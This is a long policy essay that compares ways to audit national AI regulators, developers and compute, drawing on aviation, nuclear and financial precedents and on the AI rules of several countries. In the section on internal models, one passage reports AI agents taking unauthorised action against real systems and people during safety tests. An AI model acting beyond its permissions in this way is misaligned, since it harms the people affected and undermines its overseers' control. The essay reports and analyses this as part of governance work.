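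Trade restrictions on AI would also be harder to apply than restrictions on airlines. Airport officials can see which airline has landed, but customs officers can't see which model helped design a car, and anyone can download an openly released model without going through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that controlling software will require new kinds of export control. They argue that the restrictions would be lawful because world trade rules allow measures for safety and national security, although they note that whether those rules cover AI is debatable.

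They cite two trends as evidence that the model works. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite enormous growth in traffic, and the share of countries complying with FATF's Recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Neither trend is strong evidence for audits, because aircraft improved greatly over those 75 years and compliance with the Recommendations does not measure how much money criminals launder.

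Later summaries keep the same design and repeat ideas from the 2023 report. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major players could start the organisation and make the import ban one of its standards. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes two levels of enforcement. In the basic version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its law before it can be certified.

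A more substantial addition is the plan for independent audits of developers in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). Its co-authors include Trager, Harack and Anka Reuel, who also co-wrote the IAIO proposal. Co-authors did not have to endorse every claim, but the involvement of these three suggests that they consider the two kinds of audit compatible.

The case for certifying countries depends on four premises:

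1. States can compel developers to give access that an outside body could not get.
2. Standards for regulators can be precise enough to audit.
3. Exclusion from trade is costly enough to change what governments do.
4. The system can find and correct faults before they cause serious harm.

### Can states compel access?

A national regulator can demand documents, enter a building and suspend a licence if the law allows it. An international body can do these things only if states agree, and governments with leading AI companies have good reasons to refuse. Trager and colleagues worry that foreign inspectors could learn algorithms and training methods and pass them on. In their design, the home regulator sees the secrets and acts as a "firewall", and the IAIO examines the regulator.

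A recent study of the AI developer Anthropic illustrates how much an outside body depends on the company's consent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's account, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic shared data on its training runs, computing resources and internal models' test scores, and let METR interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

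Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say where redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

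The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to people who shouldn't have it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as a way for the company to be accountable without publishing such material. But METR had access because Anthropic agreed, and the public can't see the evidence, so it has to trust METR's judgement. A regulator with legal powers would not need the company's agreement, and it could keep the unredacted evidence.

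The IAIO might not see that evidence either. A government could redact its regulator's files for the same reason that Anthropic redacted METR's report. The IAIO would then have to decide whether to certify the country without knowing what the regulator had found at the country's most advanced developer. Certifying countries therefore solves the access problem for the national regulator, but much of it remains for the IAIO.

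A more basic objection is that a leading state may lack a suitable law or be unwilling to use one. In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report very large training runs, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, none of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had an independent technical way to verify how much computation a developer had used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) attributes a retreat from more ambitious rules partly to governments' fear of falling behind their rivals.

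Supporters of certification can answer that it is meant to reduce this fear. A government risks less by regulating its companies if its rivals must do the same to keep their own certificates. An audit would also identify a missing law quickly, and ICAO's experience suggests that passing laws is the easiest part for most states. This is a good answer for a government that would regulate if others did, but it doesn't address one that wants to win the race and believes it can do without the certificate.

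### Are standards precise enough to audit?

Precise questions about AI regulation are easy to write. Two items in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a checklist for national AI rules, are whether the country's accreditation body has signed one of two international recognition arrangements and whether courts or authorities have issued decisions on foreign AI providers since 2024. An auditor can answer both from public documents, but a country could pass both without its regulator ever having examined a frontier model.

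Keeping the standards up to date is harder. ICAO typically takes about two years to adopt a standard. According to Ansari, the computation used to train the largest AI models has doubled roughly every six months, so it would grow sixteenfold over two years. A threshold that covered only the largest models when drafting began would cover many ordinary ones by the time it took effect.

The IAIO proposal's example threshold of 10^24 operations has already become outdated in this way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives a figure twenty times as high for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Belfield writes that by September 2024 the usual threshold for extra scrutiny had become 10^26, a hundred times the proposal's figure. Trager and colleagues did say that the number would need regular adjustment.

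More efficient algorithms create the opposite problem. If a developer finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, it can stay just under a threshold of 10^25 and build something that used to require 10^26. The IAIO would need to know about the discovery to lower the threshold, but the developer's government would want to keep it secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason, much as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without revealing their sources. They concede that this would not fully solve the problem, and other governments would probably be reluctant to adopt a costly rule on trust.

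The best reply is to write standards for the regulator and let it set the technical numbers. The IAIO could require every state to review its threshold twice a year, to employ people who can evaluate models, and to have the power to stop a release. These requirements would still make sense after several generations of models. ICAO's standard on testing radio beacons likewise lets each state decide the interval between tests.

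Audit results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI developer can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the company changes its models and software. A finding that a regulator has thirty qualified inspectors will stay accurate for longer. The premise therefore holds for a regulator's powers, staff and procedures, but not if people take the certificate to mean that a particular model is safe.

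### Who would pay for exclusion?

Losing access to advanced chips and foreign AI markets would be expensive for most countries. They have few other sources of advanced chips because, according to Belfield, one to three companies worldwide control many of the steps in making them. A middle-sized country that hopes to build an AI industry would have a strong reason to meet the standards.

But the countries with the leading developers also have the most bargaining power. In 2022, private investment in AI was $47.4 billion in the United States, $13.4 billion in China and $4.4 billion in the United Kingdom, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce. If the United States lost its certificate, other countries would have to give up American AI to punish it. Aviation has the same weakness with the FAA, but its most dangerous regulators are usually in countries with little traffic,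 whereas the greatest AI risks are likely to arise where the most advanced companies are.

The strong version of the proposal is meant to stop members from avoiding enforcement. If ten countries belong and one loses its certificate, the basic version leaves each of the other nine hoping that someone else will bear the cost of restricting trade. In the strong version, a member that kept trading with the excluded country would break a condition of its own certificate and could lose access to the other eight. Members would therefore enforce by default and would have to act together to avoid it.

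This works as long as trade with the eight is worth more than trade with the excluded country. If the excluded country makes most of the world's best models, several members may prefer to leave with it. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that reduces the strong agreement to the basic one, if any agreement survives.

They also give reasons why powerful states might want to join anyway. Leading countries would like safe foreign AI and open foreign markets. Their companies would prefer one set of rules to dozens, and companies under strict rules at home tend to lobby for the same rules abroad. Developers also have reason to fear an accident at somebody else's company, as the nuclear industry learned from Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. (Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, so they had some knowledge of how large AI companies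 see their interests, and perhaps also a stake in them.)

These are reasons to help found the organisation, but they would matter less to a government that later had to choose between its certificate and a military or commercial lead. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council broadly share interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that their interests in AI diverge more. The threat of exclusion would probably work on importers and on countries trying to catch up. For the United States and China, the scheme would depend on each wanting the other to be bound.

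### Is 90 days too long?

If the IAIO copied ICAO's procedure for significant safety concerns, a state would have about a month before other governments learned of a danger and another 90 days before the public did. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is twice the earlier rate of progress. At that rate, a developer would advance as far in 90 days as it used to in six months. The estimate is uncertain, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would make the equivalent roughly four to nine months.

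Some harms would also be irreversible. An airline can stop flying an unsafe aircraft, but once a thief has copied a model or a developer has released it for anyone to download, no regulator can get all the copies back. Chip controls would also come too late, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. If someone used the model to design a biological weapon, the state's corrective plan would do little to repair the harm.

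Part of this objection rests on a misreading of the aviation rule. The 90-day wait applies to ICAO's public warning, not to the repair, and ICAO has told some regulators to suspend untested beacons immediately. An AI body could likewise tell a regulator to halt a release on the day it found a problem, and could warn other governments the same day. Trager and colleagues argue that national regulators would respond faster than an international agency that had to refer violations to the Security Council. Under their licensing scheme, developers would also have to report a model before building it, when it could not yet be stolen.

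That answers the objection when the company is at fault and its regulator is competent. If the regulator is at fault, nobody outside the country can stop the release, and the IAIO can only threaten trade restrictions that take effect later. Withdrawing a certificate overnight would be faster, but it would affect every AI company in the country, so the IAIO might hesitate even when the danger was real. A better design would let the IAIO suspend exports of advanced chips to a single developer within days and keep the full trade ban for states that refuse to act.

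Even then, certification would be too slow for an emergency, which makes the fourth premise the weakest part of the argument. Certification could still usefully establish in advance that a country has someone on duty with the authority and technical skill to stop a dangerous model.

### Inspecting data centres, chips or companies

Governments could also check AI development more directly. Each way of doing so would reveal different things and require access that someone may not want to give.

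| | What it could find | Access it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of regulators | Missing laws, too few qualified staff, inspections that never took place | The regulator's files and officials | Aviation has used the method since 1999; no such body exists for AI |
| International inspection of data centres | A training run or missing chips that a government is hiding | Data centres, chip records and usage reports | Building an agency may take years or decades |
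| Hardware verification | Computation that a developer or government has not reported | Chips, and cooperation from the companies that design and make them | Cloud records are usable now; tamper-resistant meters need years of work |
| Audits of developers | Weak safeguards, poor security or risky use of models inside a company | Models, training records, internal documents and staff | Some companies already allow them |

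Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would begin by testing models and harmonising national rules, and would later try out audits and inspections of data centres. It would also certify national regulation, and states without its certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The main difference from the IAIO is that the agency would eventually carry out its own audits and inspections.

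One technique Belfield describes for national auditors would also suit an international agency. The auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. Inspectors could then visit the data centre, look for tampering and compare what they find with the usage reports.

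This would catch a government that is cheating, which is the case an audit of regulators handles worst. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement. Such a state could easily prepare convincing files for visiting auditors, and ICAO's method relies on a state's evidence being mostly genuine.

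Trager and colleagues doubt that states would accept these inspections. Under the nuclear treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the countries leading in AI. Trager and colleagues also worry that less advanced states would use the agency to learn secrets. Belfield's plan also has a technical weakness, because it assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. If it does, inspectors would only have to watch a few visible data centres, as a single training run in 2030 might draw 5 gigawatts. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers could spread training across many sites or find much more efficient methods.

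Hardware verification would move some of the checking into the chips. Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and rated how close each was to use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

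The mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. A meter inside a chip could count operations and stop when a licence ran out. One design would put 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip and still use less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100's area. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, they would be widespread enough between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, more countries may have learned to make advanced chips, and a government that makes its own would not need to buy chips with meters.

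A working meter would also be fairer than a national certificate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that if governments could verify how a buyer uses exported chips, they would have less need to ban exports to whole countries. A careful company could then buy chips even if its government had a poor regulator, whereas an airline in a Category 2 country is restricted by its regulator's rating however careful it is. But a meter only counts operations, so it can't show whether the developer has tested the resulting model or protected it from theft.

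Audits of developers are the best way to find that out. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see a company's models, training processes, allocation of computing power and internal decisions, and to interview its staff. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

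METR has already made the kind of finding that an audit of regulators would probably miss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had read a private version of the risk report and other internal data. An auditor checking a regulator would learn of such a disagreement only if the regulator had done the same work.

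Developer audits are weak because they mostly depend on the company's consent, and often on its money. A developer that wants to hide something can decline. Brundage and colleagues propose rules on auditors' independence, other ways of paying them, and a non-profit body to oversee them under government-approved standards. The United States has such a body for the auditors of listed companies. These ideas fit well with certification. A national law could require every frontier developer to admit independent auditors, and the IAIO could check that the law exists, that the audits take place and that the regulator acts on the results. Of the three alternatives, developer audits would add the most to the IAIO soonest, because they need no new chips or foreign inspectors.

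### The exclusion of military AI

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. The Chicago Convention on aviation similarly does not apply to military aircraft. But someone who stole a military AI model, unlike someone who stole an aircraft, could copy it and use it anywhere.

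Trager and colleagues propose starting with civilian AI, although they write that military competition can become much more severe than competition between companies. They add that states behind the leaders may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies build most of the leading systems. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, and the federal government invested about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules, so agreement looked feasible. Third, arms control usually takes a long time, so they think states should pursue it in parallel without delaying other efforts.

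They also expect civilian rules to influence armies indirectly. Military systems rely on civilian technology and suppliers, and people could come to expect military AI to meet civilian safety standards too. Inspectors could try out monitoring methods on companies before anyone proposed them for defence ministries. Harack's slides list this groundwork for military governance among the scheme's advantages.

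These are good reasons for the order of work, but they leave a loophole that matters most in the most powerful states. The definition depends on who is in charge of building a system and for what purpose, so a government that disliked the standards could take direct control of a project and declare it a matter of national security. Belfield's paper includes a plan for the United States and its allies to train frontier models in a joint public-private project. If a defence or intelligence agency ran such a project, the IAIO could certify every participating country and still have no authority over the most capable model any of them had built.

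The IAIO could narrow the loophole by requiring each state to report how many advanced chips it has moved out of civilian oversight, but not what it uses them for. The proposal already allows an optional register of AI chips and their owners. If a state suddenly transferred a hundred thousand chips to its defence ministry, other governments would know that its certificate covered less than it had the year before.

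## What an audit of national AI regulators would examine

ICAO's auditors measure a state against thousands of international standards. In December 2026, an auditor of AI regulators would have very little to measure a state against, because governments' promises to each other about AI are mostly general. The most specific safety promises come from companies, which an audit of states does not examine.

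### What states and companies have promised

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Each state that joins, within two years and periodically after that | The other parties, meeting as a conference | The conference decides the format of the reports |
| G7 reporting framework | Companies that choose to answer a questionnaire | Nobody | The companies' answers |
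| Seoul commitments of 2024 | The companies that signed | No outside body has the job | Each company's safety framework, and whatever else it releases |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | The panel, on AI itself; states speak at the dialogue | Nobody checks states | The panel's reports |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | AI developers, on risks and incidents | Independent experts would check developers | Undecided |

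Only the first of these puts a binding duty on states. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe, including Canada and Japan, have signed it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still gave no date for its entry into force for the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

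Articles 23 to 26 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, explained in an official commentary, set up a Conference of the Parties and require each party to report to it and maintain effective oversight at home. This resembles the peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but nobody visits a state to check whether its report is true.

The treaty is weakest on companies, which build nearly all the advanced models. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it declares its choice to the Council of Europe. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's handling of public authorities and companies to the organisation in which states negotiated it. A committee of the Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, regretted that the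 draft did not cover the two equally, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would improve matters over time. Schwab and colleagues point out that signing the treaty gives a state no duty aimed at general-purpose models. A government could therefore report fully and honestly without having examined a frontier model.

The Seoul commitments are much more specific. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The promise is specific enough to be useful to an auditor, but because the companies made it, an auditor can't hold a government responsible when one of them breaks it. The G7 framework, which grew out of the group's 2023 Hiroshima Process, has the same limitation, and the OECD publishes the companies' answers without auditing them.

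The UN's independent scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the same month. The panel could help states agree on which dangers a standard should cover, but it has no mandate to inspect national regulators.

Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, wants something firmer and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails": humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

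The second and third of these could become auditable duties if states promised to write them into law. An auditor can check a duty such as "Each state shall require developers to report serious incidents to a national authority within 72 hours", but not an assurance such as "The public can be confident". The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

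Britain would do badly in such an audit. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the country intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Britain's AI institute has no statutory mandate, so it would fail a question on whether the law lets it demand access to a model.

### What regulators can do now

The EU has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it adversarially, by trying to make it misbehave, and must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the Commission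 can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to give the Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, according to Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) in *Global AI Governance Overview*. So the Office may hold material that the public and an international auditor would find hard to get.

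It is less certain that the Office has enough technical staff. In 2025 the Commission counted more than 125 people there, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The Office buys some outside expertise, for example through a contract with METR on how to assess the risk of losing control of a model. The Commission has promised to fund an EU capacity for evaluating models by 2027, which suggests it considers the present capacity inadequate.

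The United States has no federal counterpart. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that no federal law or regulation applied to large language models in October 2025. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation works on standards and tests models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot fine them. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. An international auditor would have to decide whether one state's law counts for the whole country, a question ICAO would put to the national government.

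In China, the Cyberspace Administration leads on the rules for generative AI. Before a company launches a service to the public that could influence opinion, it has to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can ask it to explain its training data, and can suspend the service. Most of the penalties come from older laws on cybersecurity and personal data. Few other governments have this power to approve AI services before launch. But many of the checks concern political content, so an auditor interested in biological weapons or loss of control would have to find out how much of the assessment covers those risks.

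South Korea's AI Framework Act came into force in January 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents, although a draft notice that might fill part of the gap was out for consultation in the summer. A $20,000 fine will not deter a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the orders matter much more, and an auditor would want to know how many the ministry has issued.

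### Two comparisons from 2026

Two groups of researchers have compared national AI governance this year, both working mainly from public documents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by two Chinese institutions and a Cambridge researcher, has the longer list of questions. It covers 24 countries, including the United States and China. The researchers answered 130 small yes-or-no questions about each country, using documents available by 31 August 2026. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, on each of 22 indicators. They did not add up the tiers or rank the countries.

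About two thirds of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" (the top two tiers) for setting AI standards and for monitoring risks. Fewer than 40 per cent had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, about a quarter for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controls on deploying a system. ICAO finds the same pattern in aviation.

The top tiers are easier to reach than they sound. To get an A for its laws, a country needs one item from a list of rules and one regulatory action. A bill that the government has only submitted to parliament counts as a rule, and an investigation that an authority has opened into one AI product counts as an action. By this test, more than half of the countries have "relatively stable arrangements" for their laws, but an auditor would probably rate some of them lower.

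Schwab and colleagues looked at fewer subjects but asked the harder question of whether each rule is binding. They covered 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. For each one, they searched official texts for rules on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting, then asked outside experts to check their findings. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law.

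The results on testing are worse. Of 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, only six were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, placed an evaluation requirement on the company that built the model. Ninety of the 136 provided for self-assessment. Most specified a kind of test but not what result would count as a failure. The researchers also counted nine dedicated AI regulators, five of which had no enforcement powers: the safety institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and India.

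In the World Internet Conference's study, more than 40 per cent of countries had stable arrangements for independent verification, while Schwab and colleagues found hardly any binding ones. These findings can both be right because the first study accepts voluntary certification schemes. A country can earn an A in that study with a voluntary scheme that has published one conclusion about one AI system.

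Neither group is as neutral as an international body could try to be. Contributors to the World Internet Conference's study include Huawei, Alibaba and other companies that national regulators oversee. Schwab and colleagues took their definitions partly from the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge partly explains why the EU covers their framework most completely. But both groups published their criteria, so readers can see what each result is based on.

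### Why desk research is not an audit

Under ICAO's "Show me" rule, a state that cannot produce evidence for an audit question fails that question. The auditor can be this strict because the state knows the question in advance and has every chance to answer it. Missing evidence means less outside an audit, and the World Internet Conference warns that failing to find a document does not prove that a country lacks the arrangement.

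An auditor can also find out what happens in practice. Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's legal powers, but not whether it has the staff, money or skill to use them, which can make a country's oversight look stronger or weaker than it is. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", yet a desk study has to record the guidance as non-binding. An auditor could check the ministry's files to see whether companies obeyed.

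New York City shows how much a desk study can miss. A 2021 city law bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. A desk study would find a clear duty and a city department to enforce it. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while their own review of the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

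Desk research takes far fewer resources than on-site audits. Five researchers covered the 20 jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study in under eight weeks, far less time than ICAO would need to audit 20 states. An AI audit programme should use studies like these to decide which regulators to visit first.

### The eight elements as questions about AI

ICAO's eight critical elements apply fairly well to AI. The questions below are examples, and the scores are for an invented country that answered ten questions on each element.

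| Element | A question for an AI regulator | Evidence the auditor would want | Satisfactory answers out of 10 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | Can the regulator demand a developer's test results and enter its offices? | The law, and a demand sent under it | 9 |
| 2. Specific rules | Do the rules say which dangers a developer must test for, and which results must stop a release? | Rules with thresholds and dates of review | 8 |
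| 3. State system | Does the regulator have its own budget and independence from officials who promote the AI industry? | Budget, organisation chart, appointment rules | 8 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Can its own staff tell a sound safety test from a poor one? | Staff records and a practical exercise | 6 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Can it rerun a developer's tests securely? | Procedures, computing power, a secure room | 7 |
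| 6. Approval | Did it review the required evidence before each model went into use? | Files on recent models, chosen by the auditor | 3 |
| 7. Surveillance | Has it inspected developers without waiting for an incident or complaint? | Inspection plans and reports | 2 |
| 8. Resolution | When it found a problem, did it make the developer fix it? | Orders, deadlines and proof of the repair | 1 |

The country has 44 satisfactory answers out of 80, or 55 per cent. It scores 38 out of 50 (76 per cent) on the first five elements, which cover setting up a system, and 6 out of 30 (20 per cent) on the last three, which cover using it. The regulator has good laws and a decent budget but has almost never made a developer change anything. A minister would quote the 76 per cent, and a journalist might quote the 55 per cent, which makes the regulator seem about halfway to a working system. An AI audit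 should publish the two part scores from the start and never give the total alone.

The third element matters more than its place in the list suggests. South Korea's ministry both promotes and regulates the AI industry, as Japan's did with nuclear power before Fukushima. Many governments see AI mainly as an economic opportunity, so auditors would often find this arrangement.

Approval is the hardest element to carry over from aviation. An airline needs a certificate before it flies, but most countries let developers release models without approval. ICAO leaves out questions that don't apply to a state, so a government could raise its score by not requiring approval. If the invented country argued that the ten questions on approval don't apply because its law requires none, its total would rise from 55 to 58.6 per cent (41 out of 70), even though it scores only 15 per cent on the remaining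 two elements of implementation. To prevent this, the auditing body would have to count a missing duty as a failure in any state that hosts developers of advanced models, and keep "not applicable" for states that have none.

Staff competence is also difficult to judge, because a doctorate in machine learning does not show that an inspector can spot a weak test. Auditors could give the staff a file on an invented model, with a serious flaw hidden in the test results. For example, the developer might have tested an early version and released a later one, or given the model too little time to complete a dangerous task. If nobody on the staff notices the flaw, the regulator needs help. The exercise would take an afternoon, reveal no company's secrets, and be difficult to rehearse if auditors changed the file each time.

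### Drafting a warning for immediate danger

ICAO's significant safety concern needs more adaptation. As an illustration, an international body could warn other governments about a national AI regulator when all of these conditions hold:

- A developer is training, testing, using or supplying an advanced AI model.
- The activity breaches a binding safety duty, either in the country's own law or in an international standard that the country has accepted.
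- The regulator knows about the breach, or would know if it did its job, and lets the activity continue.
- The result is an immediate risk of severe harm in other countries.

Suppose a country's law requires developers to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer skips the test because a competitor is about to launch, and writes to tell the regulator. The regulator files the letter and does nothing, and the model goes on sale worldwide. This case fits the definition because millions of people are relying on a check that did not happen, even though the model may turn out to be harmless. In their warning, the auditors would recommend that the regulator suspend the model until the developer has done the test.

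Suppose a neighbouring country has no such law. The same developer could legally sell the same untested model from there, so the definition would not apply. Taken literally, the definition would let a government avoid warnings by repealing its safety laws. Aviation avoids this problem because a breach of ICAO's own standards counts even where national law has no equivalent rule, but AI has no agreed standards that could be used in the same way.

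Calling the second country's situation a "breach" would be a mistake, since its government would reasonably reply that it had broken no promise. A more honest option would be a separate notice stating that the country hosts a developer of advanced models and has no binding duty to test them, without alleging an immediate danger. Other governments could then decide whether to buy the model. FATF similarly reviews a country solely because it stays outside the system. The difficulty is that the United States might be among the first to receive the notice, depending on how much credit the auditors gave to California.

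The hardest case is a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally, for example to write software or help design the next model. Many rules do not cover such models. The EU's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the market, and China's measures on generative AI exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public. California is an exception. It requires large developers to give the state, normally every three months, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

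A model can harm outsiders before anyone releases it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues write that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. The draft definition therefore covers training, testing and internal use as well as sales.

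Even so, it would catch the internal model only in a country that already regulates internal use. The regulator would also have to know that the model exists, which it usually won't unless the law requires the developer to report it. Requiring developers to notify the regulator of powerful internal models would probably do more good than any better wording of the warning. The requirement would also be easy to meet, since it takes only a letter and no change to the model.

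### How quickly to warn, and whom

An AI body would need much shorter time limits than ICAO's. It could give the regulator 24 hours to say whether it will halt the activity, notify other governments within 72 hours if it will not, and publish a warning within two weeks if the danger remains. Some existing reporting rules already set limits this short. India's computer emergency team requires reports of certain cyber incidents, including some that involve AI, within six hours, and Brazil gives its courts 72 hours to report harm from the generative AI they use. But most of the 27 reporting provisions that Schwab and colleagues found set no fixed period. The EU's duty on the most capable models says "without undue delay", so the regulator could dispute whether a report was late, and the auditor would have no fixed deadline to check it against.

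A committee with only three days to judge a complicated technical dispute will sometimes be wrong, and a false public warning could cost a company a great deal of money. That risk is a good reason to start with a temporary halt, which is usually easy to reverse, and to let both the company and its regulator reply before the public warning. But it hardly justifies making other governments wait, because their hospitals and banks may already be using the model.

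Even two weeks may be too soon to publish some details. As with ICAO's security audits, some findings could help an attacker, for example that a developer's model weights are easy to steal. Others are only embarrassing, for example that the regulator employs just two people who can interpret a safety test. The auditing body could publish the embarrassing findings in full. For findings that could help an attacker, it could state publicly that a serious security concern exists and share the details only with governments that need them until the developer has fixed the problem. The audited state should not sit on the committee that decides what to withhold, because it will tend to classify embarrassing findings as dangerous.

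### Reading the files without taking the secrets

Trade secrets are a smaller problem for an audit of regulators than for an audit of developers. To check whether a regulator does its job, the auditor mostly needs to know what the regulator asked developers for, when they answered, who assessed the answers and what happened next. The auditor can learn this without access to the model or the details of how it was trained.

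Some files would still contain secrets, such as the unredacted safety frameworks that companies give the EU's AI Office. The auditors could read those in the regulator's building, take no copies and record only whether the regulator's decision followed from the evidence. They should choose the files themselves, because a regulator would choose the ones that reflect well on it. If the government refuses to open a file, the auditors should mark the question unsatisfactory and publicly report the refusal, so that governments have less reason to call embarrassing files secret.

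A government might accept losing points to keep information secret, and this could be the right decision for its most advanced developer. But other governments would at least learn that nobody outside the country had checked.

### Who could supply the auditors?

ICAO borrows most of its auditors from national regulators, which works because nearly every country has people who have inspected an airline. But very few governments employ anyone who has examined a frontier AI model. The largest group of people who have works at the national safety institutes, several of which already run joint tests through an international network. Most of these institutes have no enforcement powers, so their staff know how to test a model but may never have issued an order or taken a company to court. An audit team would also need people with enforcement experience from financial, nuclear or aviation regulators.

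Auditors could also come from private firms. A small industry already certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how a company manages AI. Private firms do this work because ISO does not inspect companies itself, as the think tank CEPA explains. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those firms, and in January 2026 the UK's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its scheme. These auditors know how to check records. But they certify a company's management, not the safety of its models, and they are paid by the companies that the regulators oversee. A firm that has certified OpenAI should not help judge whether a government supervises OpenAI properly.

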